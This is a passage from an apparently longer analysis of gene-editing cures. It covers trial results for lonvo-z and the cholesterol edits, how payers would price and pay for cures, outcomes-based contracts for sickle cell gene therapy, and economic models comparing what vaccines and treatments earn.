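People with hereditary angioedema lack a working version of a protein that restrains kallikrein, an enzyme that can make blood vessels leak. Their hands, face or gut swell without warning, and swelling in the throat can kill. Intellia, a US gene-editing company, developed lonvo-z to switch off KLKB1, the gene the liver uses to make the enzyme.

Intellia's late-stage trial, HAELO, enrolled 80 patients aged 16 or over and randomly gave 52 one infusion of lonvo-z and 28 a placebo. Neither patients nor doctors knew who got which. From week 5 to week 28, patients averaged 0.26 attacks a month after lonvo-z and 2.10 after placebo, according to the trial's *New England Journal of Medicine* abstract, reprinted in Ivancevich (2026), *Lonvoguran Ziclumeran*. That is a reduction of 87%, with a margin of error from 78% to 93%. In the same period, 62% of treated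 patients had no attacks and needed no other treatment, compared with 11% on placebo, and no treated patient had a serious side effect, according to Intellia (2026). The FDA has promised a faster review and is due to decide by 10 March 2027. Lonvo-z would be the first approved treatment that uses CRISPR inside the body.

Follow-up is still short for a permanent treatment. Intellia had followed half the patients in HAELO for less than eight months when it analysed the data. Stock World's *Intellia Therapeutics Aktie* (2026) reports an 89% fall in attacks across 93 patients in the company's early and late trials, some of them treated four years ago.

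Comparing lonvo-z with a placebo also makes it look better than comparing it with ordinary treatment would. In HAELO, 71% of patients had stopped taking a preventive drug before the trial (HCPLive, 2026), so the placebo group was doing worse than it would have on ordinary treatment. The main preventive drug, Takeda's Takhzyro, also cut attacks by 87% compared with a placebo in the trial that led to its approval in 2018. The table uses US list prices at launch and assumes that lonvo-z will cost $2 million, since Intellia has not announced a price.

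| Preventive drug | How patients take it | Fall in attacks against placebo | Yearly list price | Years for a $2 million infusion to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takhzyro (Takeda) | Injection every two weeks | 87% | $574,000 | 3.5 |
| Orladeyo (BioCryst) | Daily capsule | 44% | $485,000 | 4.1 |
| Dawnzera (Ionis) | Injection every four weeks | 81% | $747,000 | 2.7 |

At these prices, even an insurer that loses 21.5% of its members each year would avoid about $1.8 million of Takhzyro spending per patient. The actual savings are lower because of rebates and because almost 40% of US patients on preventive drugs don't take them consistently, according to Stock World. Still, patients changing insurers matters much less here than for most cures, because the lifelong drugs are so expensive.

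It is harder to say whether patients will want lonvo-z. Among HAELO patients who had been on a preventive drug, 63% had no attacks after lonvo-z, more than three times the share on their old drug. But people who were happy with their drug had little reason to join a trial in which a third of patients got a placebo. Lonvo-z avoids the months of steroids that put men off Roctavian. For nex-z, Intellia's other liver treatment, patients in an early trial took one steroid dose the day before the infusion and another about an hour before it, according to *Pathophysiology and Comprehensive Pharmacological Management of ATTR Cardiac Amyloidosis*. A patient who switched from Takhzyro would spend one afternoon at a clinic instead of having 26 injections a year.

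Almost the entire market would be people who already have the disease. If one person in 50,000 has it, as Intellia estimates, there are about 6,800 patients in the United States, and only about 70 more are born each year. Treating one in five of the existing patients at $2 million each would bring in $2.7 billion. After that, sales would be around $140 million a year even if every new patient chose the infusion. Investors are not counting on success. Intellia's market value was about $1.5 billion in November 2026, and it had held $628 million in cash and securities in June, so investors valued all its treatments together at around $1 billion.

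### Cholesterol treatments in human trials

High LDL cholesterol causes no symptoms, but over decades it clogs the arteries. The usual treatment is statins, which cost very little. People who need more can take injections such as Amgen's Repatha, which block PCSK9, a protein that stops the liver from clearing LDL. People born with a broken PCSK9 gene have low cholesterol and seem healthy, which suggested that switching the gene off would be safe.

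Verve's VERVE-102 does that by base editing. The results, published in May 2026, cover 35 people with inherited high cholesterol or early heart disease, most of whom had already tried strong statins together with other pills. Average LDL reductions ranged from 9% to 62%, depending on the dose, and nobody had a serious side effect from the treatment, according to 虎嗅网's *降血脂“一针管终身”？* (2026). That article reports that the effect lasted at least 18 months, while Day's *‘An extremely exciting milestone!’* (2026) reports up to a year. The top dose lowers LDL about as much as Repatha, which patients usually inject every two weeks.

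CRISPR Therapeutics, the company behind Casgevy, is testing CTX310, which cuts the ANGPTL3 gene. In its first trial, of 15 people, the highest dose lowered LDL by 49% and triglycerides by 55%. A second trial, in which only ten people had the treatment, included people with extremely high triglycerides, who risk a dangerous inflammation of the pancreas. One infusion lowered their triglycerides by 63%, according to The Biotech Times' *CRISPR Therapeutics CTX310 cuts triglycerides 63% in Phase 1b data* (2026). The FDA has also given CTX310 two designations that bring closer guidance and can shorten its review (The Biotech Times, *CRISPR Therapeutics posts $99m CASGEVY quarter as pipeline advances*, 2026). Both trials were far too small to show whether the treatment reduces heart attacks.

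### Why Lilly bought Verve

In 2025 the US drug company Eli Lilly bought Verve for about $1.0 billion, and promised Verve's shareholders up to $300 million more if VERVE-102 enters a late-stage US trial for heart disease. Verve had nearly $500 million in cash, so Lilly paid about half a billion dollars upfront for the science, or about 5% of Lilly's 2024 research budget. That is far less than Novartis paid for AveXis, but Lilly bought at a much earlier stage of development and took on more risk.

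The possible market is large. About 1.3 million Americans have the inherited form of high cholesterol, and about 25 million have disease caused by clogged arteries. If a tenth of the first group bought the treatment at $28,000 each, sales would be $3.6 billion. Many people also stop taking statins within a year or two because they feel no different, whereas a permanent edit would keep protecting them.

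Manufacturing is simpler too, because one batch of lipid nanoparticles can treat many people, whereas a factory making Casgevy has to process each patient's cells separately. A company can aim the same particle at a different gene largely by changing the guide RNA, so much of what it learns on one treatment carries over to the next. But a 50-milligram dose of lonvo-z contains over 1,500 times as much RNA as a dose of Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine, so it won't be as cheap as a vaccine.

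Lilly also had little revenue to lose, because it sells no PCSK9 drug. Each patient who has VERVE-102 is a lost customer for Amgen, Novartis or another competitor. Zepbound and Mounjaro, Lilly's weekly injections for weight loss and diabetes, are its largest products and brought in more than $36 billion in 2025, and a cholesterol edit would not replace them. Regeneron is in a similar position. It sells antibodies against PCSK9 and ANGPTL3, but nex-z, the editing treatment it is developing with Intellia, is for transthyretin amyloidosis, a disease in which a misfolded protein builds up in the heart and nerves. Regeneron has no product for that disease.

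Verve's other treatment, VERVE-201, will be a better test of how Lilly behaves as an incumbent. It edits ANGPTL3, and Lilly has also tested solbinsiran, a repeated injection that silences the same gene. For lipoprotein(a), another harmful cholesterol particle, Lilly has a long-acting injection in late-stage trials and an earlier agreement with Verve to work on an edit. If one of these injections reaches the market first, Lilly will have to decide whether to launch an edit that would reduce its sales. VERVE-201 is in human trials, and the next trial of VERVE-102 was due to start by the end of 2026, which suggests that Lilly did not buy Verve to shelve its treatments.

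### What a payer would pay for millions of patients

A cure for a rare disease can replace drugs that cost half a million dollars a year, but a cholesterol edit would replace much cheaper ones. The cholesterol drug Repatha has had a list price of about $5,850 a year since 2018, and in 2025 Amgen began selling it directly to patients for $239 a month, or about $2,900 a year. The table shows the present value of 30 years of treatment, discounted at 3% a year.

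| What the edit replaces | Present value per patient |
|---|---|
| Repatha at its list price | $115,000 |
| Repatha at the direct price | $56,000 |
| Repatha at the direct price for five years, then copies at $1,000 a year | $28,000 |
| A generic statin at $50 a year | $1,000 |

The third row is the most realistic, because Repatha's main patents expire around 2030. A payer that loses 21.5% of its members each year would save less than $8,000 of that $28,000. For a patient whose statin works, the payer would save almost nothing on drugs, and would be paying only for the better health of people who would otherwise have stopped taking their pills.

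At $28,000 each, treating one million people would cost $28 billion, more than Gilead's worldwide hepatitis C sales in their best year. Insurers have resisted smaller bills for cholesterol drugs. When the PCSK9 injections came out in 2015 at more than $14,000 a year, insurers approved fewer than half of the prescriptions, and in 2018 Amgen cut the price of its injection, Repatha, by 60%. Insurers would probably also want proof that an edit prevents heart attacks. Amgen's trial to show this for Repatha had more than 27,000 patients, and a trial of that size can cost around a billion dollars, about as much as Lilly paid for Verve.

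A subscription payment could help, since each extra dose would cost the seller fairly little. A lower price would also help, and Lilly could afford one if enough people got the treatment. At $5,000 a course, five million patients would bring in $25 billion.

### A permanent change in people who feel well

Nobody can yet undo an edit, so the evidence on safety has to be much stronger before healthy-looking people accept one.

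Small trials can miss serious harms. If a treatment harms a fraction *p* of patients, the chance of seeing no harm among *n* patients is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. With the 35 patients in the VERVE-102 trial, that chance is 5% when *p* is about 8%, so the trial can't rule out a serious reaction that affects one patient in 12. Ruling out a risk of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 patients with no such reaction.

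Intellia's experience with nex-z shows why larger patient numbers matter. In late 2025, after more than 450 people had received it in late-stage trials, a patient developed severe liver problems and later died (AllInvestView, *Intellia Therapeutics, Inc. Earnings Recaps*, 2025), and the FDA halted both trials. The agency had lifted its hold by March 2026, after the company agreed to monitor patients' livers more closely and treat problems with steroids, according to MedCity News (2026). Intellia (2026) has since analysed samples from more than 600 patients and found the highest liver enzyme levels in carriers of one variant of an immune gene. If that holds up, a blood test could identify the people most at risk.

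One death among several hundred mostly elderly patients with a serious heart or nerve disease doesn't establish a rate. But if the risk were one in 450, treating a million people for cholesterol would kill more than 2,000 of them. In 2024 Verve stopped enrolling patients for VERVE-101, an earlier version of its treatment, after one of them had raised liver enzymes and a low platelet count. Verve blamed the particle and switched to a different one for VERVE-102.

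The editor can also alter DNA in the wrong place. Laboratory tests of lonvo-z found some unintended editing in a non-coding part of MAPK1, a gene involved in cell growth, apparently without affecting how the gene works. *Hereditary angioedema*, the review that describes this, argues that doctors should think carefully before using an irreversible treatment when several reversible ones work. The advice applies even more to cholesterol, where statins have decades of safety data. The best first candidates are people with inherited high cholesterol whose LDL stays high despite taking every available pill, because they face heart attacks in middle age and have the most years of protection to gain.

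### Less money for gene therapy, but more for treatment inside the body

Investment in cell and gene therapy fell sharply after the pandemic boom. The Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the industry's trade group, counted about $23 billion raised in 2021, less than $12 billion in 2023 and about $15 billion in 2024. Intellia's research spending has continued to fall, from $205 million in the first half of 2025 to $163 million in the first half of 2026, partly because lonvo-z had finished its main trial. Its income from partners fell from $31 million to $23 million over the same period. Investors were still willing to back a good result, and Intellia raised $195 million by selling shares in April 2026, the month it announced that HAELO had succeeded.

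Large companies have been leaving some parts of the field and buying into others. In October 2025 Takeda and Novo Nordisk announced they were ending their cell therapy work. That year AbbVie also agreed to pay up to $2.1 billion for Capstan, and Bristol Myers Squibb $1.5 billion for Orbital. Both start-ups use lipid nanoparticles to reprogramme a patient's immune cells inside the body, which would spare companies the cost of processing each patient's cells in a factory.

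## Outcomes-based contracts for sickle cell gene therapy

Unlike a cholesterol edit, Casgevy treats people who are very ill and whose lifelong drugs often fail them. But treatment takes most of a year and includes chemotherapy. The list price is $2.2 million, and trials are still too short to show whether the benefit lasts for life. To address the price and this uncertainty, the US government negotiated an outcomes-based contract, which ties part of the price to how patients fare.

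### Sickle cell disease and its two gene therapies

People with sickle cell disease inherit a faulty gene for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. Their red cells turn stiff and crescent-shaped and block small blood vessels. The blockages cause attacks of severe pain, called crises, and over the years lead to strokes and damage the lungs and kidneys. More than 100,000 Americans have the disease, most of them Black, according to *Cell and Gene Therapy Access Model*, a fact sheet from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare and oversees Medicaid. Between 50% and 60% of patients are on Medicaid.

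The main lifelong drug, hydroxyurea, is a cheap pill that nearly halves the number of crises. Pfizer withdrew a newer drug, Oxbryta, in 2024 over safety concerns. A bone marrow transplant can cure the disease, but fewer than one patient in five has a healthy sibling who is a match.

The FDA approved two gene therapies for sickle cell disease in December 2023. Casgevy, from Vertex and CRISPR Therapeutics, edits the patient's blood stem cells so that they make fetal haemoglobin, the form babies have before birth, which keeps red cells from sickling. In the main trial, 29 of 31 patients went at least a year without a severe crisis. Lyfgenia, from bluebird bio, uses a virus to add a working haemoglobin gene to the same kind of cell. Of 32 patients, 28 had no crises between 6 and 18 months after the infusion. Lyfgenia's label carries a warning about blood cancer because two patients who received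 an earlier version developed leukaemia. Its list price is $3.1 million.

These prices are hard to justify by savings alone. CMS estimates that the disease costs the health system $3 billion a year, or about $30,000 per patient. Thirty years of that spending, discounted at 3%, has a present value of about $590,000, roughly a quarter of Casgevy's price. Patients with severe disease cost more than average, but few cost close to $450,000 a year, as Hemlibra does. The case for paying these prices depends on longer life and better health. Taking those benefits into account, ICER estimated in 2023 that a fair price for either therapy was between $1.35 million and $2.05 million. Casgevy's list price is slightly above that range, and Lyfgenia's is far above it.

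### Most of a year in treatment

A patient first needs a specialist hospital that offers the therapy and a payer that approves it. The hospital gives regular blood transfusions for about two months to dilute the sickled cells. Doctors then inject a drug that moves stem cells from the bone marrow into the blood, and a machine filters them out over two or three days. Patients in the Casgevy trial typically needed two rounds of this, and some needed as many as six, with at least two weeks between rounds.

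The cells go to a factory for editing and testing, which can take up to six months. When they are ready, the patient has four days of busulfan, a chemotherapy drug that clears the old stem cells from the marrow. The hospital returns the edited cells in a short infusion, and the patient stays in the hospital for four to six weeks until new blood cells appear. Busulfan causes hair loss and mouth sores, usually damages fertility and can have fatal complications. Many patients are in their teens or twenties, so they must decide whether to freeze eggs or sperm before treatment.

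About 40 patients had cells collected by mid-October 2024 (CRISPR Therapeutics, 2024), and 39 had received infusions by the end of September 2025 (CRISPR Therapeutics, 2025). These were probably mostly the same people, which suggests that nearly a year passes between the first collection and the infusion.

### How an outcomes-based contract works

The payer and the manufacturer first have to agree on an outcome that both can check. Bluebird offered US payers a contract for Lyfgenia based on hospital stays for pain crises. Hospital stays are convenient to track because they appear in the insurer's own billing records. But this measure misses crises that patients get through at home, which can also be severe.

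The parties next agree how long to track patients' outcomes. Bluebird's contract ran for three years after the infusion. A longer period tests durability better, but the manufacturer waits longer to learn what it has earned, and more patients are lost to follow-up.

Somebody then has to collect the data, from the insurer's own claims or from a patient registry (a database to which hospitals report), which also records symptoms and blood counts. Finally, the contract sets the refund. For Zynteglo, its $2.8 million gene therapy for beta-thalassaemia, bluebird promised to repay up to 80% of the price if a patient still needed regular transfusions within two years. That outcome is unusually easy to judge, because a patient either needs transfusions or doesn't. Success is harder to define in sickle cell disease. A patient whose crises fall from six a year to one is much better but has not been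 cured, and the contract has to specify whether that counts as failure.

### What a rebate is worth

If a $2.2 million therapy fails in 10% of patients and the manufacturer refunds half the price for each failure, the average refund is $110,000 per patient treated. That lowers the expected price by 5%, to $2.09 million. Even a full refund would lower it by only 10%. As a share of the price, the expected saving is the failure rate multiplied by the refund rate, so it should be small for any therapy that works well enough to be worth buying at this price.

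The rebate is worth more if the therapy works less well than the trials suggested, which is possible because the trials were small. If the true failure rate for Casgevy were 20%, a trial of 31 patients would have had two or fewer failures about 4% of the time.

| Share of patients in whom it fails | Average price with a 50% rebate | Cost per success, no contract | Cost per success, with the rebate |
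|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.09 million | $2.44 million | $2.32 million |
| 25% | $1.93 million | $2.93 million | $2.57 million |
| 40% | $1.76 million | $3.67 million | $2.93 million |

The contract insures the payer against unexpectedly poor results. It also gives a manufacturer a cheap way to show confidence in its therapy, since refunds cost little if failures are rare. But it does little to make the treatment more affordable. A state that treats ten patients in a year still owes $22 million that year. Any refund arrives up to three years later, and there is a 35% chance that the therapy works for all ten and the state gets nothing back. The manufacturer can also cancel the expected saving by setting the initial price 5.3% higher.

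Outcomes-based contracts save payers more on treatments that often fail. Spain pays for Yescarta and Kymriah, a similar cancer treatment from Novartis, in two installments. The second is due after 18 months, and only if the patient is still in remission. In Yescarta's main trial, about four in ten patients were still in remission after two years. At that rate, if half the price depended on remission, Spain would save around 30% on average.

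### What earlier contracts repaid

Companies and insurers in the United States rarely publish refunds. Novartis offered not to charge the $475,000 price of Kymriah if a child with leukaemia had not responded within a month. Spark's contract for its retinal gene therapy, Luxturna, tied refunds to tests of patients' sensitivity to light after one to three months and again after 30 months. Neither company reported how much it refunded. The haemophilia and muscular atrophy therapies were also sold with refund terms.

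European countries have tried these schemes for longer, with modest results. In 2002 Britain agreed to buy four multiple sclerosis drugs on condition that the companies would cut their prices if the drugs did worse than promised. The scheme followed about 5,000 patients for ten years. The two-year results were worse than expected, but the scheme's scientific advisers thought it was too early to act, and the companies kept their prices. The ten-year results were better and supported the original prices. Keeping the prices may have been right, but for a decade the payer carried the risk that the contract was supposed to remove. Italy has run registries with refunds tied to individual patients since 2006, but has recovered only a few per cent of its spending on the drugs involved.

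England's NHS instead pays a confidential discounted price to treat sickle cell patients with Casgevy while it gathers more data, and then decides whether to keep paying. This protects it from buying a disappointing therapy for years, but it gets no money back for patients already treated.

### Lost patients, paperwork and Medicaid's best price

Payer turnover also weakens these contracts. If a commercial insurer loses 21.5% of its members each year, it will still cover fewer than half of the treated patients after three years. Because it can't see hospital bills that another insurer pays, it will miss many of the treatment failures unless the contract requires tracking patients who leave.

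US law created a second obstacle by giving companies a strong reason to keep refunds small. A company that wants Medicaid to cover its drugs must normally give the programme a rebate of at least 23.1% of the average price, or match its best price to any private buyer if that is lower. For a therapy priced at $2.2 million, the minimum rebate leaves a state paying about $1.69 million. If one private patient's therapy failed and the insurer got $1.1 million back, regulators could, under the old rules, treat the remaining $1.1 million as the best price. The company would then owe every state an extra $590,000 per Medicaid patient treated that quarter. With ten such patients, the $1.1 million refund would cost the company another $5.9 million.

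Since July 2022 CMS has let companies report a separate best price for an outcomes-based contract, as long as they offer the same contract to every state. Both sickle cell therapies reached the market after that change, so the best-price rule hindered them much less than it had hindered Luxturna.

### The Cell and Gene Therapy Access Model

A small state Medicaid programme has little bargaining power with the only two makers of a treatment, and it may treat too few patients to judge whether the treatment works. Under the Cell and Gene Therapy Access Model, CMS negotiates on behalf of the states. Vertex and bluebird had agreed terms by the end of 2024, and each state could then choose whether to join.

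CMS (2025) announced that 33 states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico had signed up, covering about 84% of Medicaid patients with the disease. Participants get a guaranteed discount on every patient, plus rebates if the therapy fails to deliver the promised benefit. The guaranteed discount probably matters more, because in the example above a further 10% off the price would save twice as much as the rebate, and would do so immediately. CMS keeps the terms confidential, so outsiders can't tell how large the discount is, which outcome triggers a rebate or how much a state would recover.

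The manufacturers also pay for patients to freeze eggs or sperm, which most state programmes don't cover. Before the model, federal officials had warned Vertex that paying for this for Medicaid patients could break the anti-kickback law. The fertility coverage may bring in more patients than the rebates will, because it removes a cost that patients would otherwise face.

The data come from the Center for International Blood and Marrow Transplant Research (CIBMTR), a registry that already tracks transplant patients. According to CIBMTR's *CMS Innovation Center's Cell and Gene Therapy (CGT) Access Model*, a hospital tells the registry when it plans to use either therapy, asks the patient for consent and then reports medical results for as long as the study lasts. The hospital gets $1,000 when it enrols its first patient and a fee for each form. Patients can fill in surveys on pain, fatigue,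 sleep, depression and money worries, and get a $25 gift card before the infusion and $10 for each later survey.

A registry partly solves the problem of lost patients, because hospitals can keep reporting on patients who change insurers. But it relies on patients agreeing to take part, and the study's entry rules require them to have been at least 12 when treated, although the FDA has since approved Casgevy for children from the age of two.

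CMS offers each state up to $9.55 million for setting up the scheme, reaching patients and tracking data, or $334 million if all 35 participants drew the full amount. At the example's rebate of $110,000 per patient, it would take about 3,000 patients to recover that much. Some of the money should help patients get treated, which is worth paying for in itself. But judged only as a way to recover money when treatment fails, the scheme looks poor at present numbers.

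The first patients in the model will also need years of follow-up before CMS can judge whether the contracts worked. Vertex infused only 64 patients with Casgevy worldwide in 2025, so at most a few dozen Medicaid patients received it under the model that year. CMS (2025) said in July 2025 that it intended to consider adding other diseases. A disease for which treatment promised larger savings, or failed more often, would test the approach more fairly.

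### Paying in instalments

Instalments reduce the first bill, which rebates do not. If a payer spreads $2.2 million over five equal yearly payments without interest, it owes $440,000 at treatment. The payments have a present value of $2.08 million at 3%, so the delay is worth slightly more to the payer than the 50% rebate in the example.

Linking the instalments to results combines both ideas. If treatment fails in 10% of patients, all within the first year, the payer makes only one of the five payments for those patients. This saves an average of 8% of the full price per patient treated, and the payer never has to seek a refund.

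Instalments relieve a state's budget only temporarily, though. A state that treats ten patients a year pays $4.4 million in the first year instead of $22 million. By the fifth year it is paying for five groups of patients and owes $22 million, the same as if it had paid upfront. Instalments help most with a one-off surge, such as the backlog of hepatitis C patients in 2014, and sickle cell therapy has had no such surge so far. In a country with many insurers, instalments also face the problem Danzon described, because a patient's next insurer never agreed to the debt.

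Bluebird tried an outcomes-based contract in Europe with Zynteglo. It asked €1.575 million in five payments of €315,000, with the last four due only if the treatment was working. This spread out the cost and limited what payers would lose if the therapy failed, but Germany still would not accept the total price, and bluebird withdrew from Europe in 2021.

### Casgevy's sales

Casgevy sold slowly for its first two years, but its sales have since grown quickly. The table gives worldwide sales in millions of dollars, including sales for patients with beta-thalassaemia.

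| Quarter | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 14 | 43 |
| Second | 30 | 76 |
| Third | 17 | 99 |
| Fourth | 54 | – |

The $99 million for the third quarter is nearly six times the figure a year earlier, as The Biotech Times also reports. Vertex (2026) reported $76.4 million for the second quarter, so the third-quarter figure fits the 30% rise given in *Vertex Pharmaceuticals Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Wilder, 2026).

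Few patients have been treated. CRISPR Therapeutics (2026) counted 64 infusions in 2025, 30 of them in the last quarter. The year's $116 million works out at about $1.8 million per patient, 18% below the US list price. Wilder reports about 200 infusions in the third quarter of 2026, but this is almost certainly the total since launch, which would give an average of about $1.7 million. If all 200 had taken place in that quarter, the average would be less than $500,000. More than 750 people had started the process by then, though this probably includes some who had not yet had cells collected. CRISPR Therapeutics (2026) estimated that more than 60,000 people aged 12 and over were eligible in the countries that had approved the therapy, about 37,000 of them in North America and Europe. Casgevy has so far treated about one in 300 of those eligible.

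The therapy still loses money. CRISPR Therapeutics bears 40% of the costs and takes 40% of the profits. Its net expense on the partnership was $40.3 million in the second quarter of 2026 (CRISPR Therapeutics, 2026). If that is its share of the loss, the two companies together lost about $100 million that quarter on $76 million of sales. They would need to treat roughly 100 patients a quarter to break even, and somewhat more after counting the cost of making each extra dose. Judging by sales, they treated 50 to 60 in the third quarter.

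Vertex can afford to wait because its cystic fibrosis drugs, which patients take for life, are in effect paying for the launch of Casgevy, a one-time cure. Those drugs brought in $3.3 billion in the same quarter, about 33 times as much as Casgevy.

### The sale of bluebird bio

Bluebird had no such income. Its three US-approved gene therapies, Zynteglo, Lyfgenia and one for the rare brain disease cerebral adrenoleukodystrophy, each sold to small numbers of patients. In 2024 it had revenue of about $84 million and lost more than $200 million. It had also counted on receiving a voucher for faster FDA review of a future drug, a reward for developing treatments for rare childhood diseases, and had arranged to sell it for $103 million. The FDA refused the voucher, partly because Lyfgenia used the same added gene as Zynteglo.

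In 2025 the investment firms Carlyle and SK Capital bought bluebird for about $50 million upfront, less than the list price of 17 courses of Lyfgenia. Investors had valued it at more than $10 billion in 2018. The new owners renamed it Genetix Biotherapeutics and still sell Lyfgenia. Bluebird had offered outcomes-based contracts for its therapies from the start and signed them with large US insurers, so a lack of them can't explain its failure. It would have struggled under any payment system, because Lyfgenia cost $900,000 more than Casgevy, carried the cancer warning and had no clear advantage in its trial.

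For anyone deciding whether to fund a cure, bluebird is a more worrying example than AveXis, whose owners sold the company to Novartis before Zolgensma was approved. Bluebird kept its therapies through approval and lost nearly everything. A large company can absorb several years of losses while hospitals learn to give a treatment, but a small one with the same product may run out of money before the patients arrive.

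### Payment or the treatment itself?

In the United States, payment seems to explain only a small part of the slow start. By the end of 2025 about 90% of US patients had access to Casgevy through a payer, according to CRISPR Therapeutics, but only 64 people worldwide received it that year. Fewer than 300 patients had been referred to a treatment centre by the end of September 2025, which is under 1% of those eligible in North America and Europe alone. Some doctors may not have referred patients because they expected a payer to refuse, but that can't account for the more than 99% who were not referred.

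The delay between cell collection and infusion also makes it unlikely that the Access Model caused the growth in 2025, because most patients infused that year had given their cells in 2024 or early 2025, before most states had joined. The model may have contributed to the rise in first collections, which nearly tripled to 147 in 2025. Those patients account for much of the rise in sales in 2026. Hospitals were opening treatment centres over the same period, so the two effects are hard to separate. There were already 45 centres worldwide in October 2024, and each had to train staff and find its first patients.

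In parts of Europe, payment was a bigger obstacle. German patients could not get Casgevy through their ordinary insurance until May 2026, more than two years after the European Commission approved it. Patients in a country without a price agreement can't choose the therapy, even if they are willing to go through chemotherapy.

Sickle cell patients have worse lifelong drugs than haemophilia patients and much more to gain from gene therapy, yet most have not come forward for it. The most likely reason is the burden of treatment. A young adult with several crises a year has to accept months of hospital visits, probable infertility and a small risk of death, often while working or caring for children. Many will reasonably wait, especially as the treatment may soon get easier. Approval for younger children makes about 5,500 more patients eligible, but their parents face the same choice about chemotherapy.

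Vertex is working on a gentler way to clear the old stem cells, but it has not yet reached human trials. CRISPR Therapeutics is trying to edit stem cells inside the body, as Intellia does with liver cells, which could remove the need for both cell collection and chemotherapy. If either approach works, it would probably raise sales more than any change to the contract, and far more of the 60,000 eligible patients might ask for treatment. Treating even a tenth of them at $1.7 million each would cost about $10 billion, which is enough for instalments and guaranteed discounts to matter.

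## Advance purchase commitments and prizes

By promising a reward in advance, governments and donors can influence whether a company starts work on a cure that may be ten years away. Rebates and instalments have little effect on that decision because they change how payers buy a cure that already exists. Most advance promises have been for vaccines, which, like cures, people take a few times at most.

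### Why a vaccine can earn less than a treatment

Buyers can pay upfront what a lasting cure or vaccine is worth. This answers the common argument that drug companies won't develop such products because they would lose repeat sales. VoxEU, an economics site, quotes the comedian Chris Rock, who said that expecting a drug company to cure AIDS was like expecting Cadillac to make a car that lasts 50 years. *Preventives Versus Treatments* (Kremer and Snyder, 2015) gives a different reason why vaccines earn less than treatments. Companies sell vaccines before anyone knows who will fall ill, and treatments afterwards.

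Their example has 100 people and a disease that does $100 of harm to anyone who catches it. Ninety people have a 10% chance of catching it, and the other ten are certain to. A company can sell a vaccine or a treatment, each of which works perfectly and costs nothing to make. People know their own risk but the company doesn't, so it charges everyone the same price. The vaccine earns at most $1,000, either by selling to all 100 people at $10 or by selling only to the ten who are certain to fall ill at $100. The treatment sells for $100 to everyone who falls ill, which means the ten and, on average, nine of the ninety, so it earns about $1,900.

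The vaccine prevents the same $1,900 of harm, but the company can't collect all of it because people's risks differ. If everyone had a 19% chance of falling ill, the company could charge each person $19 and earn the full $1,900. More variation in risk widens the gap between what the treatment and the vaccine earn. Adding 900 people with a 1% risk would mean nine more cases and raise the treatment's sales to $2,800, while the vaccine would still earn at most $1,000.

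This can lead a company to develop the wrong product. If the vaccine cost $1,100 to develop and the treatment $1,800, the company would choose the treatment, although the vaccine would do as much good for $700 less. If the treatment cost $2,000, the company would develop neither.

Kremer and Snyder used a US health survey to estimate how large the gap might be for real diseases. For HIV, they worked out each person's risk from the number of sexual partners they reported. A small minority reported a great many, so the risk is very uneven. The estimates in the second column account for richer people being willing to pay more. This makes a treatment harder to price too, which narrows the gap.

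| Disease | Preventive's earnings as a share of a treatment's | The same, allowing for income |
|---|---|---|
| HIV | 26% | 38% |
| Heart attack | 43% | 62% |
| HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer | 55% | 80% |

HPV is so common that the risk can't be very concentrated, and companies did develop a vaccine for it.

Kremer and Snyder then looked at 58 infectious diseases that US health authorities track. Of these, 37% had a vaccine and 76% had a drug. They marked a disease as having concentrated risk if it spread through sex or animal contact, occurred only in certain habitats, or mainly affected a group such as hospital patients or soldiers. These diseases were 41 percentage points less likely to have a vaccine but only 5 points less likely to have a drug, and the drug difference could easily be due to chance. The results changed little after allowing for the type of organism and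 how common the disease was. This fits the theory, but with 58 diseases and a yes-or-no label, the test can't rule out other explanations, such as that diseases with concentrated risk may be harder to vaccinate against.

The economist Alex Tabarrok replied to an early version of the argument in 2004, in Marginal Revolution's *Vaccines*. Tabarrok admired the logic but doubted that it mattered much, because in a competitive industry some company will make any vaccine that covers its costs, even if a monopolist would rather sell a treatment. Tabarrok also suspected that vaccines and drugs usually differ more in cost than in profit, so that science mostly decides which one gets made. Competition doesn't help when a vaccine can't cover its costs, so in the example nobody would develop the $1,100 vaccine, however many companies there were. Tabarrok has been right about cost in the case of HIV so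 far, as governments have paid for several large vaccine trials without finding a vaccine good enough to license.

Infectious diseases also lead to free riding, because each vaccinated person makes infection less likely for everyone else, who then have less reason to pay. Goodkin-Gold, Kremer and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal vaccine subsidies for endemic diseases*, compare a vaccine with a drug that removes a patient's symptoms for life after one course but doesn't stop the patient infecting others. If a single seller offers either product, and the product works perfectly and costs nothing to make, its earnings depend on R₀, the number of people one patient infects when nobody is immune. The vaccine earns a share (1 − 1/√R₀)² of the value of keeping everyone healthy, and the drug earns a share 1 − 1/R₀.

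For HIV, with an R₀ of about 4, the vaccine earns 25% and the drug 75%. For measles, with an R₀ of about 16, the vaccine earns 56% and the drug 94%. The gap is smaller for measles because people who skip the vaccine will probably catch the disease, so most are willing to pay for it.

A company's preference for the drug isn't always bad for society. In *Do Pharmaceutical Firms Have An Inherent Bias Against Developing Vaccines Versus Drugs?*, Goodkin-Gold, Kremer and colleagues (2023) calculate that a drug would have done more good than a vaccine against the first strain of Covid-19 if both were 80% effective, because people already infected could have used the drug.

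### How much of this applies to cures

In these models, a cure counts as a treatment. Patients buy it after they fall ill, so its maker can charge for the whole harm of the disease. The drug that Goodkin-Gold and colleagues model is in effect a one-time cure for the person taking it, and for HIV it earns three times as much as the vaccine. A cure can also be sold to people who are already ill, whom Kremer and Snyder (2013), in *When Is Prevention More Profitable than Cure?*, describe as a captive market even if a vaccine arrives later. Their argument therefore gives no reason to expect companies to neglect cures in favour of lifelong drugs, since both are sold to the same patients.

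Buyers of a one-time treatment for people who aren't ill yet, such as Lilly's cholesterol edit, would be paying to avoid a heart attack that many of them would never have. The heart attack estimates suggest that if buyers paid for it themselves, it might earn only 43% to 62% as much as an equally good treatment for people who are already ill.

A cure can also earn less than a vaccine, because people usually learn how badly a disease will affect them only after they catch it. Polio, for example, is mild for most people but paralyses a few. People buying a vaccine expect the average harm, while patients buying a cure know how ill they are and differ in what they would pay. In the earlier example of a cure worth anything from nothing to $100,000 per patient, a seller charging one price collected only half of the total value.

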